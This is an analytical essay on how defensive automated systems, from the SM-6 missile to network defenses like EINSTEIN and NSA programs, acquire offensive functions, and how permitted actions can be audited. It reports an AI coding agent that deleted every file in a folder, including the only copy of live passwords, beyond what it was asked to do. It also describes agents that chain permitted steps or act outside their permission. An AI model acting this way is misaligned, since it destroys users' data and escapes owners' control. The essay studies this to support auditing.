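# How Defensive Autonomous Systems Gain Offensive Functions, and How Their Permitted Actions Can Be Fixed and Audited

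## What it means for a defensive system to gain offensive functions

On February 3, 2016, US Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced that the Pentagon was modifying the SM-6, a missile that warships fire at incoming aircraft and missiles, so that it could also sink enemy ships (U.S. Navy, *SECDEF Carter Visits Naval Base San Diego*, 2016).

Many automated systems protect something. A missile battery guards a ship, one program blocks intruders on a company's network, and another limits a trading firm's losses when prices fall. Their owners often let them act without asking a person first, because an attack can be over before anyone has read the alert. Owners can grant this permission easily when the worst mistake would mainly affect them, but it becomes much more consequential if the same system can later hit a ship that has fired nothing or break into a computer in another country. Owners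 also have a lasting incentive to extend such systems, because adapting equipment already in service tends to cost less than building something new. Breaking Defense (2016) attributed the missile's conversion partly to a Pentagon push to find new uses for old weapons cheaply.

Carter announced that change publicly. Other changes happen without an announcement, and some without anyone deciding on them. Scope creep is growth in what a deployed system does or is allowed to do beyond the purpose for which its owner approved it. This definition is hard to apply mainly because the purpose of protecting something can be interpreted broadly.

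### Defensive and offensive functions

A defensive function is an action that stops or absorbs an attack or a loss at the thing the system protects. An offensive function is an action against a target that is not attacking at that moment, or on property or systems that belong to someone else. (An incoming missile belongs to someone else too, but destroying it on its way in stops the attack at the thing under protection, so it stays on the defensive side.)

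Defensive and offensive functions are hard to separate in air defense. A commander may be able to save a ship by shooting either at a missile in flight or at the launcher it came from. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on the subject, defines destroying threats that try to get through friendly airspace as "defensive counterair" and attacks on missile sites and airfields as "offensive counterair". The Joint Chiefs prefer offensive counterair because it leaves the defenders with less to stop. It also includes destroying enemy missiles already in the air, as close to their source as possible, so the boundary between the two categories is not exactly at launch. A launcher that fired a minute ago and is now reloading is even harder to classify. A strike on it is an offensive function because the launcher is not attacking at that moment, but a crew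 waiting for the next missile would be unlikely to call the strike offensive.

On computer networks, the equivalent pair is blocking an attacker and entering the attacker's computer. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), both can be defensive missions. "Internal defensive measures" take place inside the defended network. "Response actions" take place outside it, without permission from the affected system's owner, and may include physically damaging enemy equipment. *Cyberspace Operations* classifies missions only by the intent of the authority that orders them, not by the action, unit or tool, so the same intrusion into a foreign computer can be defensive or offensive depending on that intent.

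Labeling a system by its intent is of little use for tracking what it has become, because a program could go from blocking connections to breaking into computers and still be called "defensive". Its logs can show which computer it altered, but they contain no comparable record of why. The military's own rules on permission are closer to what an auditor needs. A standing order covers internal measures on the Defense Department's network, whereas response actions require a separate, coordinated order. The permission therefore changes at the edge of the network, as does the classification under the definition above. Under that definition, disabling a server while it is attacking is an offensive function, though many people would think it justified. "Offensive" therefore has to describe an action's target and reach, without implying that the action was wrong.

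In trading, "defensive" and "offensive" apply only by analogy, since a fall in share prices is not an attack. A defensive function protects against a loss, for example by selling part of a holding once its price drops below a set level. An offensive function seeks gain at others' expense, for example by buying from a slower dealer before the dealer can correct an outdated price. One important difference from hacking is that the dealer offered to trade, whereas the owner of a hacked computer did not agree to the intrusion.

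### What a system can do, may do and does

A system's capability is what it can technically do. Its permitted actions are the ones its owner has authorized, even if it could do more. Its actual use is what it has done.

A small test of AI agents (AI models that take actions through software tools) shows the difference between what a system can do, what it is authorized to do, and what it does. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Code a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were trash, and one was an old backup holding the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The agent could delete any of the five, but the request covered only the trash. In one version of the test, it deleted everything. Qu and colleagues class this as a failure of authorization, not capability, and their formal definition does not depend on whether the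 task succeeded. An action is "overeager" if it falls outside what the request explicitly or implicitly authorizes and either changes something or reads from a place marked in advance as sensitive.

Capability, permission and use can each grow without the others. Engineers may add a capability that nobody has permission to use. If it stays in the deployed system, unused but available to be switched on, it is a dormant function. An owner may widen the permission without changing the machine. Use may also exceed a permission that has not changed, as in the example of the tidied folder.

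### Comparing versions

Let P0 be the set of actions that the owner first approved, and Pn the set of permitted actions in version n. The system's scope has grown if Pn contains an action that is not in P0. It has grown quietly if the owner who approved P0 did not approve the added action.

Suppose a company runs a program to guard its network, and consider four actions:

- a: record a suspicious connection
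- b: block the connection at the company's own firewall
- c: cut an infected company computer off from the network
- d: log in to the machine the attack came from and delete the attacker's tools

The head of security approves actions a, b and c, so P0 = {a, b, c}. Version 1 drops c, giving P1 = {a, b}, so scope has not grown. Version 2 has P2 = {a, b, d}. Its scope has grown because d is not in P0, even though P2 and P0 contain the same number of actions. The addition is also offensive because d acts on a machine that belongs to someone else. Growth is not always offensive. For example, sending the administrator an e-mail would also be a new action, but a harmless one. The growth was open if the head of security signed off on d, and quiet if the supplier put d into a routine update that an employee installed without knowing d was in it.

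The comparison works only if each action's description includes its limits and the baseline stays P0. Without the limits, "block for an hour" can become "block permanently" with no change to the list. If each version is compared only with the one before it, each of ten small additions looks trivial and no one sees their combined effect.

For AI agents, even P0 may be partly guesswork. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's boundary as B = (D, T, S, H), where D is the data it may access, T the tools it may use, S the scope of its task and H how long it may carry on. But part of that boundary comes from what the paper calls implicit professional norms, which nobody has written down, so an auditor has to reconstruct P0 before comparing anything with it.

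Comparing lists also misses some growth. If the agent acts outside its list, P0 and Pn can be identical, and only comparing the log with P0 will reveal the change. Combinations of permitted actions are harder to detect. An agent permitted to read customer records and send e-mail can e-mail those records to a stranger, and a control that checks one call at a time will allow it because each step is on the list. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this semantic privilege escalation, a sequence of individually authorized calls whose combined effect exceeds the intended authorization.

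### Koops on function creep

Scholars of surveillance and technology law call this kind of change "function creep" and have worried about it for years, mostly in databases. Hundreds of publications a year used the term, but no one had analyzed it until Bert-Jaap Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined it as a change in the proper activity of a system that processes data, where the change is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

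"Imperceptibly" modifies "transformative". People may see the change itself but fail to notice that it alters the kind of thing the system is. The company's guard program might first block attackers for longer, then block whole ranges of addresses, then "block" an attacker by shutting down the attacker's server. Calling each step blocking makes it seem like more of the same, but the last step is a break-in. Koops describes this as a change that looks linear but is really non-linear.

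The change is "contestable" because nobody recognized it as a change in kind, so the discussion it called for never took place. People are entitled to ask for that discussion afterwards, though they might lose the argument and the new function might turn out to be a good idea. For Koops, this missing acknowledgment also separates function creep from innovation, which can transform a system just as much.

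Function creep in this sense overlaps with quiet growth, but it depends on whether people recognized the significance of a change rather than whether they approved it. An official can approve an addition without understanding what it does to the system. US states, for example, set up prescription-monitoring databases as a healthcare tool for prescribers. State laws then explicitly opened them to the police, and in many jurisdictions the same data now serve criminal investigations. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a 2026 article on medical data, treats this as function creep, although legislatures voted for the access. By contrast, *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) attributes to Koops the idea of expansion "without an explicit decision". That is narrower than Koops's definition, which can cover a decision whose significance nobody saw.

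Arif Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, argues that function creep is the normal condition of algorithmic systems because they are built for repurposing, and that calling it an exception hides the question of who decides what a system's "proper" activity is. Kornweitz also describes a case in which nothing in the system changed. When the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data company Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government might suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and retaliate, even though Palantir had no access to the personal data.

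The point about who decides is a good one, because P0 records what someone with authority approved, which may be far from what the people affected by the system would have accepted. The claim that creep is normal is a weaker objection, since even routine growth can show up as a difference between two lists. The workers' fear in Syria was real, but it is evidence that outsiders could not check what the system did, not that its functions had grown.

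### What to keep apart from scope creep

In a malfunction, a system carries out an approved action badly. An air defense battery that misreads its radar and shoots down a friendly aircraft has malfunctioned, but shooting down aircraft was already one of its approved actions.

Misuse by an outsider is a separate case. Someone might steal the controls or hide instructions in text that an AI agent will read, which is called prompt injection. Cao and colleagues use "authorization drift" for cases where an agent oversteps while pursuing its user's goal, without anyone telling it to. They exclude both outsider attacks and permissions that were too broad on the first day. In the notation, permissions that start too broad are a badly chosen P0, which can lead to a lot of harm even if it never grows.

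An openly decided change of role, such as the SM-6's, enlarges the set of permitted actions. But the responsible authority has also approved a new purpose, and the new actions fall within it. People may still oppose the decision, but they know that it was made and who is responsible for it.

### Three tests for a case

Showing that a system has gained an offensive function requires documents establishing that its original purpose was defensive. The best evidence is a contract, order or specification from before the change. Later accounts are weaker because a manufacturer advertising versatility and a critic alleging a scandal both have reasons to misrepresent the past. If the early documents list attack among the system's purposes, it has not gained an offensive function, even if it is called defensive.

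Equipment in service that receives an update is clearly still the same deployed system. A new product that shares a name or some parts with an old one is a different system, since it needs its own approval. AI agents fall somewhere between, because a company can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the agent's name, passwords and permissions. It makes sense to count the agent as the same system, because it still acts under the old approval.

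The change may have been approved by the original authority, by another body, or by nobody. Often the approver is unknown, particularly with weapons and intelligence tools, and a missing public record does not show that approval was missing. Calling the growth quiet requires evidence, not just an allegation, about who approved it, if anyone did.

### Routes of growth

Growth can reach a deployed system in several ways:

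- A software update gives a weapon already in service new kinds of target.
- Code left behind as a dormant function starts running again, as happened at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012.
- Owners or lawmakers widen the rules of use and leave the machine alone.
- The purpose stays the same while the limits around it weaken, which Markus Naarttijärvi, in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), calls a safeguard rollback.
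- Surrounding technology makes an old permission reach further, as when access to phone records, once a list of numbers dialed from a landline, came to reveal a person's movements minute by minute.
- A permission granted for one job remains usable after the job is done, an exposure that *CreepScope* (2026) measures in AI agents.
- An agent chains together permitted steps into a result that nobody permitted.
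- An agent takes a step outside its permission because the step helps with the task.

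## Air defense missiles given new targets by software

The SM-6 is the clearest example of a software update giving a weapon already in service a new kind of target. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, advertised the unchanged hardware in *One missile, many missions* (2016), where a vice president said, "One missile with one hardware configuration performs all three missions". The three missions are shooting down aircraft and cruise missiles, stopping ballistic missiles near the end of their flight, and hitting ships. One missile can do all this because most steps in an air defense engagement work the same way whether or not the target is flying.

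### From radar track to impact

US cruisers and destroyers fire the SM-6 through Aegis, a combat system that connects radars, computers and launchers. An engagement against an aircraft runs roughly as follows:

1. The ship's radar measures the aircraft's position again and again, and a computer joins the measurements into a track with a speed and a heading.
2. The computer works out where the aircraft will be by the time a missile could get there, and when to launch. This is the fire-control solution.
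3. After launch, the ship sends the missile corrections as the aircraft moves (midcourse guidance).
4. Near the target, the missile switches on its own radar, the seeker, and steers itself. Alternatively, the ship lights up the target with a radar beam and the missile homes in on the reflection.
5. A sensor in the missile detects the target close by and sets off the warhead.

The description of the guidance steps comes from *Standard Missile (SM)-6*, a 2018 assessment by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions.

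The first difficulty in targeting a ship is detecting it. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the Earth's curve hides distant objects near the surface. A radar can detect a target up to about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometers away, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in meters. A radar 15 meters above the water can detect an aircraft at 10,000 meters from about 430 kilometers away, but a ship 20 meters tall from only about 34 kilometers. The Pentagon wanted to hit ships more than 200 nautical miles (370 kilometers) away, so the track had to come from somewhere else.

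The Navy had already solved this problem for air defense. Raytheon's *Six Reasons Why All Eyes Are on Standard Missile-6* (2015) advertised that a ship could use data from another ship or an airborne sensor to fire at a threat its own radar could not detect, and that the missile could receive target updates in flight. The Navy called this arrangement Integrated Fire Control – Counter Air. DOT&E recorded in 2016 that the Navy used a related concept, Integrated Fire Control – Collateral, for surface targets.

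A ship's future position is easier to predict than an aircraft's. At its top speed of Mach 3.5, the SM-6 takes about six minutes to fly 200 nautical miles. In that time, a target moving at airliner speed covers some 50 nautical miles, while a fast warship covers about three. But the missile needs a different flight path to attack a ship. According to The War Zone's *SM-6 Missile Closer To Proving Hypersonic Weapon Intercept Capability*, it attacks surface targets in a ballistic mode, climbing and then falling toward them.

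The seeker probably needs the most new software. It can use an aircraft's speed to separate it from the background, but a ship barely moves, sits among radar reflections from the waves, and may have other ships nearby. The fuze also has to go off at the right moment over a deck instead of beside a wing. The Navy keeps the missile's detailed performance secret, so outsiders can work out what the software must do to hit a ship, but not exactly how it does it.

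A software update cannot enlarge a missile's warhead. The SM-6's warhead weighs 64 kilograms, compared with more than 200 for a dedicated anti-ship missile such as the Harpoon, according to *Standard Missile-6 (SM-6)* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS cites the analyst James Holmes's view that a hit would more likely disable a warship temporarily than sink it.

### How the SM-6 became an anti-ship missile

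Program descriptions from 2004 and 2009 listed only air targets for the SM-6. DOT&E's *Standard Missile-6 (SM-6) Family of Missiles*, a 2022 assessment, describes the first two versions as air defense weapons developed against anti-ship cruise missiles and manned aircraft. The missile entered service in November 2013, and by 2015 Raytheon was also demonstrating it against ballistic missiles, which were a new kind of target but still a defensive one, since the missile was stopping incoming warheads.

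On January 18, 2016, the destroyer USS John Paul Jones fired an SM-6 off Hawaii at the Reuben James, a decommissioned American frigate, and sank it. Dillow (2016) reported in *U.S. Navy Is Turning Anti-Aircraft and Cruise Missiles into Ship Killers* that this was the first time an SM-6 had destroyed a surface target at sea. The test proved that the missile could find and hit a ship. It is weaker evidence that the missile could sink one in war, since the frigate had no crew to fight fires, jam the seeker or shoot back.

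Officials then gave different accounts of whether the capability was new. "We are going to create a brand-new capability," Carter told reporters on February 3, according to USNI News' *SecDef Carter Confirms Navy Developing Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile for Cruisers, Destroyers* (2016). A month later the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which runs the Navy's ship programs, said in *Navy successfully tests new SM-6 capability* (2016) that the same shot proved a "legacy" anti-ship capability of Aegis and the older SM-2 missile had carried over into the SM-6.

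NAVSEA's account fits the history better. In April 1988 the frigate USS Simpson fired Standard missiles, the family that includes the SM-6, at an Iranian missile boat in the Persian Gulf. The naval analyst Eric Wertheim told USNI News that the SM-6's anti-ship mode should surprise nobody because the SM-2 had one too. Still, Carter had a point about range, since the older missiles could not reach a ship 200 nautical miles away. The SM-6 was also a new product with its own approved purpose, so its permitted actions did not automatically include an ability inherited from its predecessor.

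The Pentagon kept the change secret until Carter spoke. When USNI News asked a senior defense official in 2015 whether the Navy was working on an anti-ship version, the official replied, "you will never get anyone to confirm that." Hudson Institute's *The U.S. Navy's Surface Force Just Got a Lot Deadlier* calls the modification "heretofore highly classified". Although the public could not have detected the change in 2015, it was ordered by the Navy and the Pentagon, which owned the missile and were responsible for its purpose. Pellerin's *Carter Details Proposed 2017 Budget Capability Improvements for Navy* (2016) reports that Carter also told sailors that Congress would make the final decision on the budget.

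NAVSEA's *SM-6 testing displays missile's range and versatility* (2017) announced four successful flight tests in April 2017, the first with software that combined air warfare, ballistic missile defense and anti-ship warfare. A program manager declared the software ready for delivery to sailors. For the same month, however, DOT&E listed three interceptions, one miss and one missile that failed to launch, and none of its descriptions mentions a surface target. The tests may have shown that the combined software still worked against air targets, but they added little evidence about its use against ships.

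The SM-6 counts as the same deployed system because its new mode did not require a new missile. In Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Standard Missile-6 passes rigorous graduation tests* (2017), Raytheon's program director said the company had kept upgrading the missile's software after deployment began and testing the missile "to learn more about what it could do". This work continued years after the Navy had approved the missile's first purpose.

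### Approval ahead of testing

Operational testing determines whether a weapon does its job when ordinary crews use it under conditions close to combat. A demonstration such as the Reuben James shot shows only whether the weapon can do something at all.

In 2018 DOT&E noted that the Navy had upgraded the SM-6 to hit surface targets but "has not yet operationally tested the capability". In 2019 DOT&E reported that the Navy was not planning operational tests, or assessments of how much damage the missile would do, for the missions it was adding under the Future Capabilities Demonstration project. DOT&E considered the additions significant improvements and helped plan the Navy's engineering tests, but it still asked for the missing assessments, and it asked for damage assessments again in 2020.

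The Navy ran engineering tests and demonstrations in 2021. DOT&E concluded in 2022 that the data showed additional anti-ship capability under a limited set of conditions. The data were not enough to show whether the modified missiles were reliable and usable enough for service, or whether they would withstand cyberattack or heavy electronic interference. DOT&E again recommended operational and damage testing. In its assessment for 2024, it told the Navy to address the 2022 recommendations, which were still open eight years after the Reuben James sank.

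Officials with the proper authority approved the anti-ship mode, and the Navy may have judged that its own trials were good enough or that realistic target ships cost too much. But the Navy approved the mode without the kind of independent evidence it had for the air defense role, in which DOT&E had judged the missile effective apart from a classified deficiency.

The list of targets also kept growing. The War Zone's *Navy To Supersize Its Ultra Versatile SM-6 Missile For Even Longer Range* credited the missile with a "latent" ability to attack land targets, a plausible example of a dormant function. DOT&E's 2024 assessment lists land targets along with air and surface targets, and includes "strike" among the missile's capabilities. An auditor who compared that description only with the 2022 one, which already covered ships and "defensive and offensive operations", would find a modest addition,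 although most of the target list is new since the 2009 description.

### Why the Navy wanted one missile for both jobs

Defense Daily's *Funding for Anti-Ship SM-6, Additional F-35Cs and F-18s Included in Budget* reported that Carter told sailors the change was a good deal for taxpayers because they were getting "two capabilities in one missile". The program's accounts support his cost argument. According to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2018), the original development program cost $933 million and was last funded in fiscal 2012. By the time Carter spoke, the Navy had paid for the airframe, the seeker and the link to the ship.

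Space also mattered, because a destroyer carries its missiles in a fixed number of vertical launch cells, which are hard to reload. If each missile can do only one job, the Navy must guess before the ship sails how many of each type it will need. A wrong guess matters less if a missile can do several jobs, but an SM-6 fired at an enemy ship is no longer available to stop an incoming missile. Adding permitted actions can therefore weaken the original protection even if the defensive software is unchanged.

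The Navy also had a strategic motive. After the Cold War, it had concentrated on striking land targets and defending its aircraft carriers, which left its destroyers short of long-range weapons against other ships as China's fleet grew. Under a policy called "distributed lethality", it wanted every ship to be a threat. NAVSEA quoted an admiral who said the SM-6 gave the fleet "an offensive over-the-horizon engagement capability", so the Navy's own description agrees with the definition based on targets.

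The Department of Defense's acquisition report placed the SM-6 in a "fleet area defense role" while listing "launch platforms" among its targets. The missile's anti-ship mode can be defensive or offensive, depending on whether the target is launching missiles at the time.

### The missile moves ashore

In November 2020 the US Army chose the SM-6 and the Tomahawk cruise missile for a new land-based launcher, the Mid-Range Capability. "Adapting existing systems as much as possible will allow us to move faster" than ordinary procurement, a general said in the Army's *Army Awards Mid-Range Capability Other Transaction Agreement* (2020). The Army awarded Lockheed Martin an agreement worth up to $339.3 million to combine the missiles with launchers and an operations center. On July 15, 2025, soldiers in Australia's Northern Territory sank a target at sea with an SM-6 in the system's first live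 firing outside the continental United States, according to the Army's *Army deploys, fires midrange capability during Talisman Sabre 25* (2025).

The Army's battery is a new system, and the Army wanted it for long-range attack from the start, so it did not gain an offensive function later. A legal limit had also disappeared. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 would have prohibited both missiles in this role until the United States withdrew in August 2019, as Reif and Bugos (2021), in *U.S. Selects Missiles for INF-Range Capability*, pointed out. (Russia had already complained that the launchers at Aegis Ashore, a land-based missile defense system, could fire Tomahawks.)

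By 2026 the dual role had become a selling point. Naval News' *Raytheon awarded $24.4 billion multi-year contract for SM-6 interceptors* (2026) described a five-year order, with two optional years, for a munition that conducts "both offensive strikes and missile defense missions". Naval News' *New US Navy Missile to Support Hypersonic Strike, Air Defense Roles* describes a planned missile whose common upper stage would sit on different rocket motors, some for strike and others for air defense. If the Navy approves it in that form, P0 will include attack from the start.

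### Three other surface modes

Air defense missiles could attack ground targets before they had software in the modern sense. The US Army's Nike Hercules, in service from 1958, was built to destroy Soviet bombers. It had no seeker, so one ground radar tracked the target, another tracked the missile, and an analog computer steered the missile by radio. For a ground target, the crew entered a map position in place of the radar track, and the computer guided the missile to a point above the target and sent it into a dive.

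The ground role was offensive, but the Army openly listed it as a secondary mission. It counts as an added function only if the earliest requirements did not include it. South Korea later developed a separate ballistic missile from the design and tested it in 1978.

The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy began putting on ships in 1980 as a last defense against missiles. It uses its own radars to search for, track and fire at them, automatically if the crew allows it. A version introduced around 1999 added a thermal camera and a surface mode for small, fast boats. This required new hardware as well as software, and the Navy bought it openly as an upgrade to the same gun. The new mode is still defensive when used against boats attacking the ship, and the gun's short range gives it far less potential for offensive use than the SM-6.

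Russia's use of the S-300 in Ukraine is clearly offensive. The Soviet Union built the system to shoot down aircraft and missiles, but in 2022 Russian forces began firing its missiles at ground targets, including in cities. In an intelligence update of July 22, 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence said Russia was increasingly using the missiles in a "secondary ground attack mode" because it was short of missiles made for ground attack. The ministry warned that they were likely to miss their targets and kill civilians because they were not designed for this role and their crews had little training in it.

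The S-300's secondary mode suggests that Russia used an old capability more widely instead of inventing a new one. The governor of Ukraine's Mykolaiv region said that Russia had fitted some missiles with satellite guidance, which would be a real modification, but that was a wartime allegation. Firing on this scale is hard to explain without orders from commanders, but those orders are not public. The evidence that Russia used the S-300 offensively is therefore much stronger than the evidence that anyone quietly added an offensive function to it.

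### Has air defense lowered the standard of human control?

The international security scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that decades of operating automated air defenses have also changed what militaries accept as human control over force. Each system takes over more of the detecting, identifying and prioritizing of targets. The operator is left to approve or veto the computer's proposal, often within seconds and without a good way to check it. Because militaries treat this as normal, it becomes the standard for later weapons, although no government has openly debated it. This practice can determine what counts as the "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons calls for.

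In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries in their original, defensive role shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The battery's crew was formally in charge but had very little time to question the classification, so human control did little to protect the aircraft.

The argument applies less well to the surface modes, because time pressure is the reason operators get left out of decisions, and an attack on a ship or a building usually involves less of it. A crew planning to sink a warship 200 nautical miles away can take minutes or hours to confirm what it is. The new Phalanx mode arguably increased human control, since the thermal camera let operators identify a boat before firing. In the S-300 strikes, people chose the targets, and the harm came from those choices and from the weapon's inaccuracy.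 More human involvement at launch would not have prevented it.

Firing an SM-6 at a ship can allow more time for judgment than air defense does, but the person giving the order may still have to rely on information they cannot check. The crew may never see the target and has to trust a track supplied by another ship or aircraft. Near the end of the flight, the missile's seeker can steer it without the ship's help, possibly with other vessels close by. Updates in flight let the crew correct an outdated position, but they help only if the source of the track has identified the right ship.

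Bode and Watts are more persuasive about how standards change than about which direction they move. A practice can become normal because it continues, even if nobody defends it as a rule. The SM-6's testing history partly fits this pattern. DOT&E kept asking for realistic anti-ship tests, the Navy kept the missile in service without them, and the Army adopted it despite the missing tests.

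## Network defenses that began to act on other people's machines

A network defender who wants to stop an attack at its source has a harder time identifying the target than a crew firing at a distant ship. Intruders often send their traffic through computers they have already taken over, so the machine that appears to be attacking may belong to a hospital or a small business that knows nothing about the attack. A mistake does little harm if the defense only blocks that machine, but it can do much more if the defense gets into the machine and changes something.

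### From watching traffic to acting outside

Network defenses reach outward through five functions. Each needs more access than the one before, and most need more legal authority. In the United States they work roughly as follows:

1. Observing traffic. The defense gets a copy of what passes some point on the network, either brief records (which computers connected, when, and how much they sent) or the full content. Owners can generally monitor their own networks to protect them. A government agency watching another organization's network needs that organization's agreement or a legal power to do so.
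2. Raising an alarm. Software compares the traffic with descriptions of known attacks, called signatures. This often means reading content, so privacy law matters more, although the software still leaves the traffic alone.
3. Blocking. The defense has to sit in the path of the traffic or control a device that does. Owners may refuse traffic on their own networks, but anyone blocking it for them needs their permission, because a false alarm can cut off legitimate users.
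4. Redirecting. The defense needs control over where a connection ends up. It might send an infected office computer's calls to a harmless server instead of the attacker's. That affects only the owner's computers. Seizing an internet address that someone else registered affects an outsider, and usually takes a court order.
5. Acting on an outside machine. The defense needs a way into a computer that someone else owns. Entering it without permission is generally a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, unless an exception applies, such as the one for authorized law enforcement and intelligence work.

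According to the legal website Lawfare, the main legal boundary for private companies, as for the military, is the edge of the network. The technical boundary is less sharp because a device that can block traffic is already positioned to alter it. A small software change may therefore require a completely different legal authority.

### EINSTEIN: from traffic records to blocking

The US government's EINSTEIN program went from observing network traffic to redirecting it in nine years. Its founding document, the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment EINSTEIN Program* (2004), describes a system for collecting, analyzing and sharing security information across civilian agencies. The system kept records of connections, which analysts searched for suspicious patterns. EINSTEIN 2, from 2008, added signatures and automatic alerts.

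The White House then planned to block intrusions. Its *Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative* called intrusion prevention "the next evolution of protection" for civilian agencies. In 2010 DHS ran an exercise in which an internet provider diverted one agency's traffic through the new equipment. Dark Reading's *Feds To Test Cybersecurity System* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, had developed most of the technology.

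In 2013, under EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, internet providers directed by DHS began blocking malicious traffic entering or leaving government agencies' networks. They could filter infected e-mail and redirect infected government computers away from hostile addresses. Computerworld's *DHS use of deep packet inspection technology in new net security system* (2013) reported that DHS had acknowledged the system could read electronic content.

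DHS, the responsible department, approved a large expansion of EINSTEIN's permitted actions, and none of the new actions were offensive. It also assessed the privacy effects of each phase, so outsiders can compare versions using official documents, which is rare for a security system. However, the privacy group EPIC (2010) noted that DHS had released the assessment of the exercise but kept the full EINSTEIN 3 assessment classified. In 2013 DHS named a presidential directive as its authority for the monitoring, and EPIC's *DHS Releases Revised Privacy Impact Assessment on Internet Monitoring Program* (2013) described the group's lawsuit to obtain that directive, which the public could not read for some years.

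### TUTELAGE and MonsterMind

Public knowledge of the NSA's defenses comes mainly from leaks. On January 17, 2015, the German magazine Der Spiegel published a large set of NSA documents, some of them about a system called TUTELAGE. Ars Technica's *NSA Hijacked Existing Malware To Spy On N. Korea* describes TUTELAGE as a system that monitors traffic to and from US military networks and defends them against attack. Ars Technica could not establish whether the documents came from Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor behind the 2013 leaks.

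According to Ars Technica, TUTELAGE connects to two other NSA systems, Turmoil and Turbine, which let the agency detect, deceive, block and repurpose other people's attacks. Reusing an attacker's tools against an outside machine would be an offensive function, but a defensive system's connection to an offensive one does not prove that the defensive system itself attacks anything. The digital rights group EFF lists a leaked file as "NSA Program TUTELAGE to Instrumentalize Third Party Attack Tools". That title is weak evidence of offensive use, because the wording probably came from journalists. The researcher Christopher Parsons lists what appears to be the same document as "TUTELAGE 411".

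*Net Defense from Encrypted Communications* (2014), a 2012 NSA presentation, describes a program that decrypts traffic to protect networks, using some of the same tools as the agency's spying. It is better evidence of how much access a defense can come to need. These documents are good evidence of what the NSA could do, but much weaker evidence of scope creep, because they don't show that the agency had approved TUTELAGE for something narrower.

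MonsterMind rests on Snowden's word alone. In August 2014 Wired published an interview in which Snowden described an NSA program that would look for the beginnings of foreign cyberattacks and block them from entering the country. Similar programs had existed for decades, according to the passage that Schneier (2014), in *New Snowden Interview in Wired*, quotes, but MonsterMind "would automatically fire back, with no human involvement". That would have taken it from blocking to acting on outside machines in one step. (The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would not have applied, since it excludes cyberspace systems.)

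No public document confirms the program. The NSA did not comment to Wired, and Latin Post's *Snowden* (2014) pointed out that Snowden had left the agency more than a year earlier, so the NSA might have changed or dropped the program since then. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* presented MonsterMind as a plan, which does not show that a deployed defense gained an offensive function.

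### China's Great Cannon

In March 2015 an attacker flooded the website of GreatFire.org, a group that resists Chinese censorship, with traffic. Ten days later the attacker did the same to two of the group's GitHub pages. Much of the traffic came from the browsers of ordinary people outside China who had visited sites that load material from Chinese servers. A system inside China had replaced some of that material with code that made their browsers join the attack.

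*China's Great Cannon* (2015), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, concluded that the attack came from a separate offensive system, the Great Cannon, which was "not simply an extension of the Great Firewall", the system China uses to block foreign websites. The two shared a location on the network but had different designs. The Firewall works from a copy of the traffic and adds forged messages to break off connections, whereas the Cannon sits in the path of the traffic and can remove or replace it. Several early reports had blamed the Firewall, which would have made the attack a case of a blocking system turned into a weapon.

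Vern Paxson and others reported in a later workshop paper that China's Great Firewall and Great Cannon had some similarities in code and shared network locations. According to CCAS, an Indian research center, Bill Marczak, who co-wrote the Citizen Lab report, believed that the same authority ran both systems because they operated on the same physical link.

On this evidence, the Great Cannon is not the same deployed system as the Great Firewall. Treating China's whole censorship apparatus as one system that gained an offensive function would make almost any new government weapon an example of growth. It would also stretch the word "defensive", since the Firewall mainly stops people from reading things. The more useful lesson is that whoever built the Cannon had access to a point on the network where the state already controlled the traffic. There is no public record of who approved placing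 it there.

### The Kaspersky reports

An antivirus program starts with more access than most network defenses because it has to read a computer's files to find malicious ones. It also constantly receives new signatures and may send suspicious files to its maker for analysis. Its maker can therefore change what it looks for by sending a new signature, without changing the program itself.

In October 2017 The New York Times reported that Russian government hackers had used antivirus software from Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow company, to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programs. Israeli spies who had broken into Kaspersky's network reportedly watched them do it. The newspaper, which relied on current and former officials it did not name, called the software an improvised global search tool, according to *Spy vs spy vs spy as Israel watches Russian hackers*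 (2017). Some 400 million people used Kaspersky's products. Silicon Republic's *Israeli intelligence warned US of Russian spies using Kaspersky software* (2017) described one reported victim, an NSA contractor who kept secret files on a home computer.

Kaspersky denied knowing about the Russian hacking or taking part in it. Two weeks later, the company acknowledged that its software had taken the source code of a secret American hacking tool from a personal computer in the United States (Reuters, *Kaspersky Lab Admits It Obtained a Suspected NSA Hacking Code*, Fortune, 2017). The company said that the software had flagged an archive as malicious in the ordinary way, and that the chief executive ordered the copy deleted once an analyst saw what it was.

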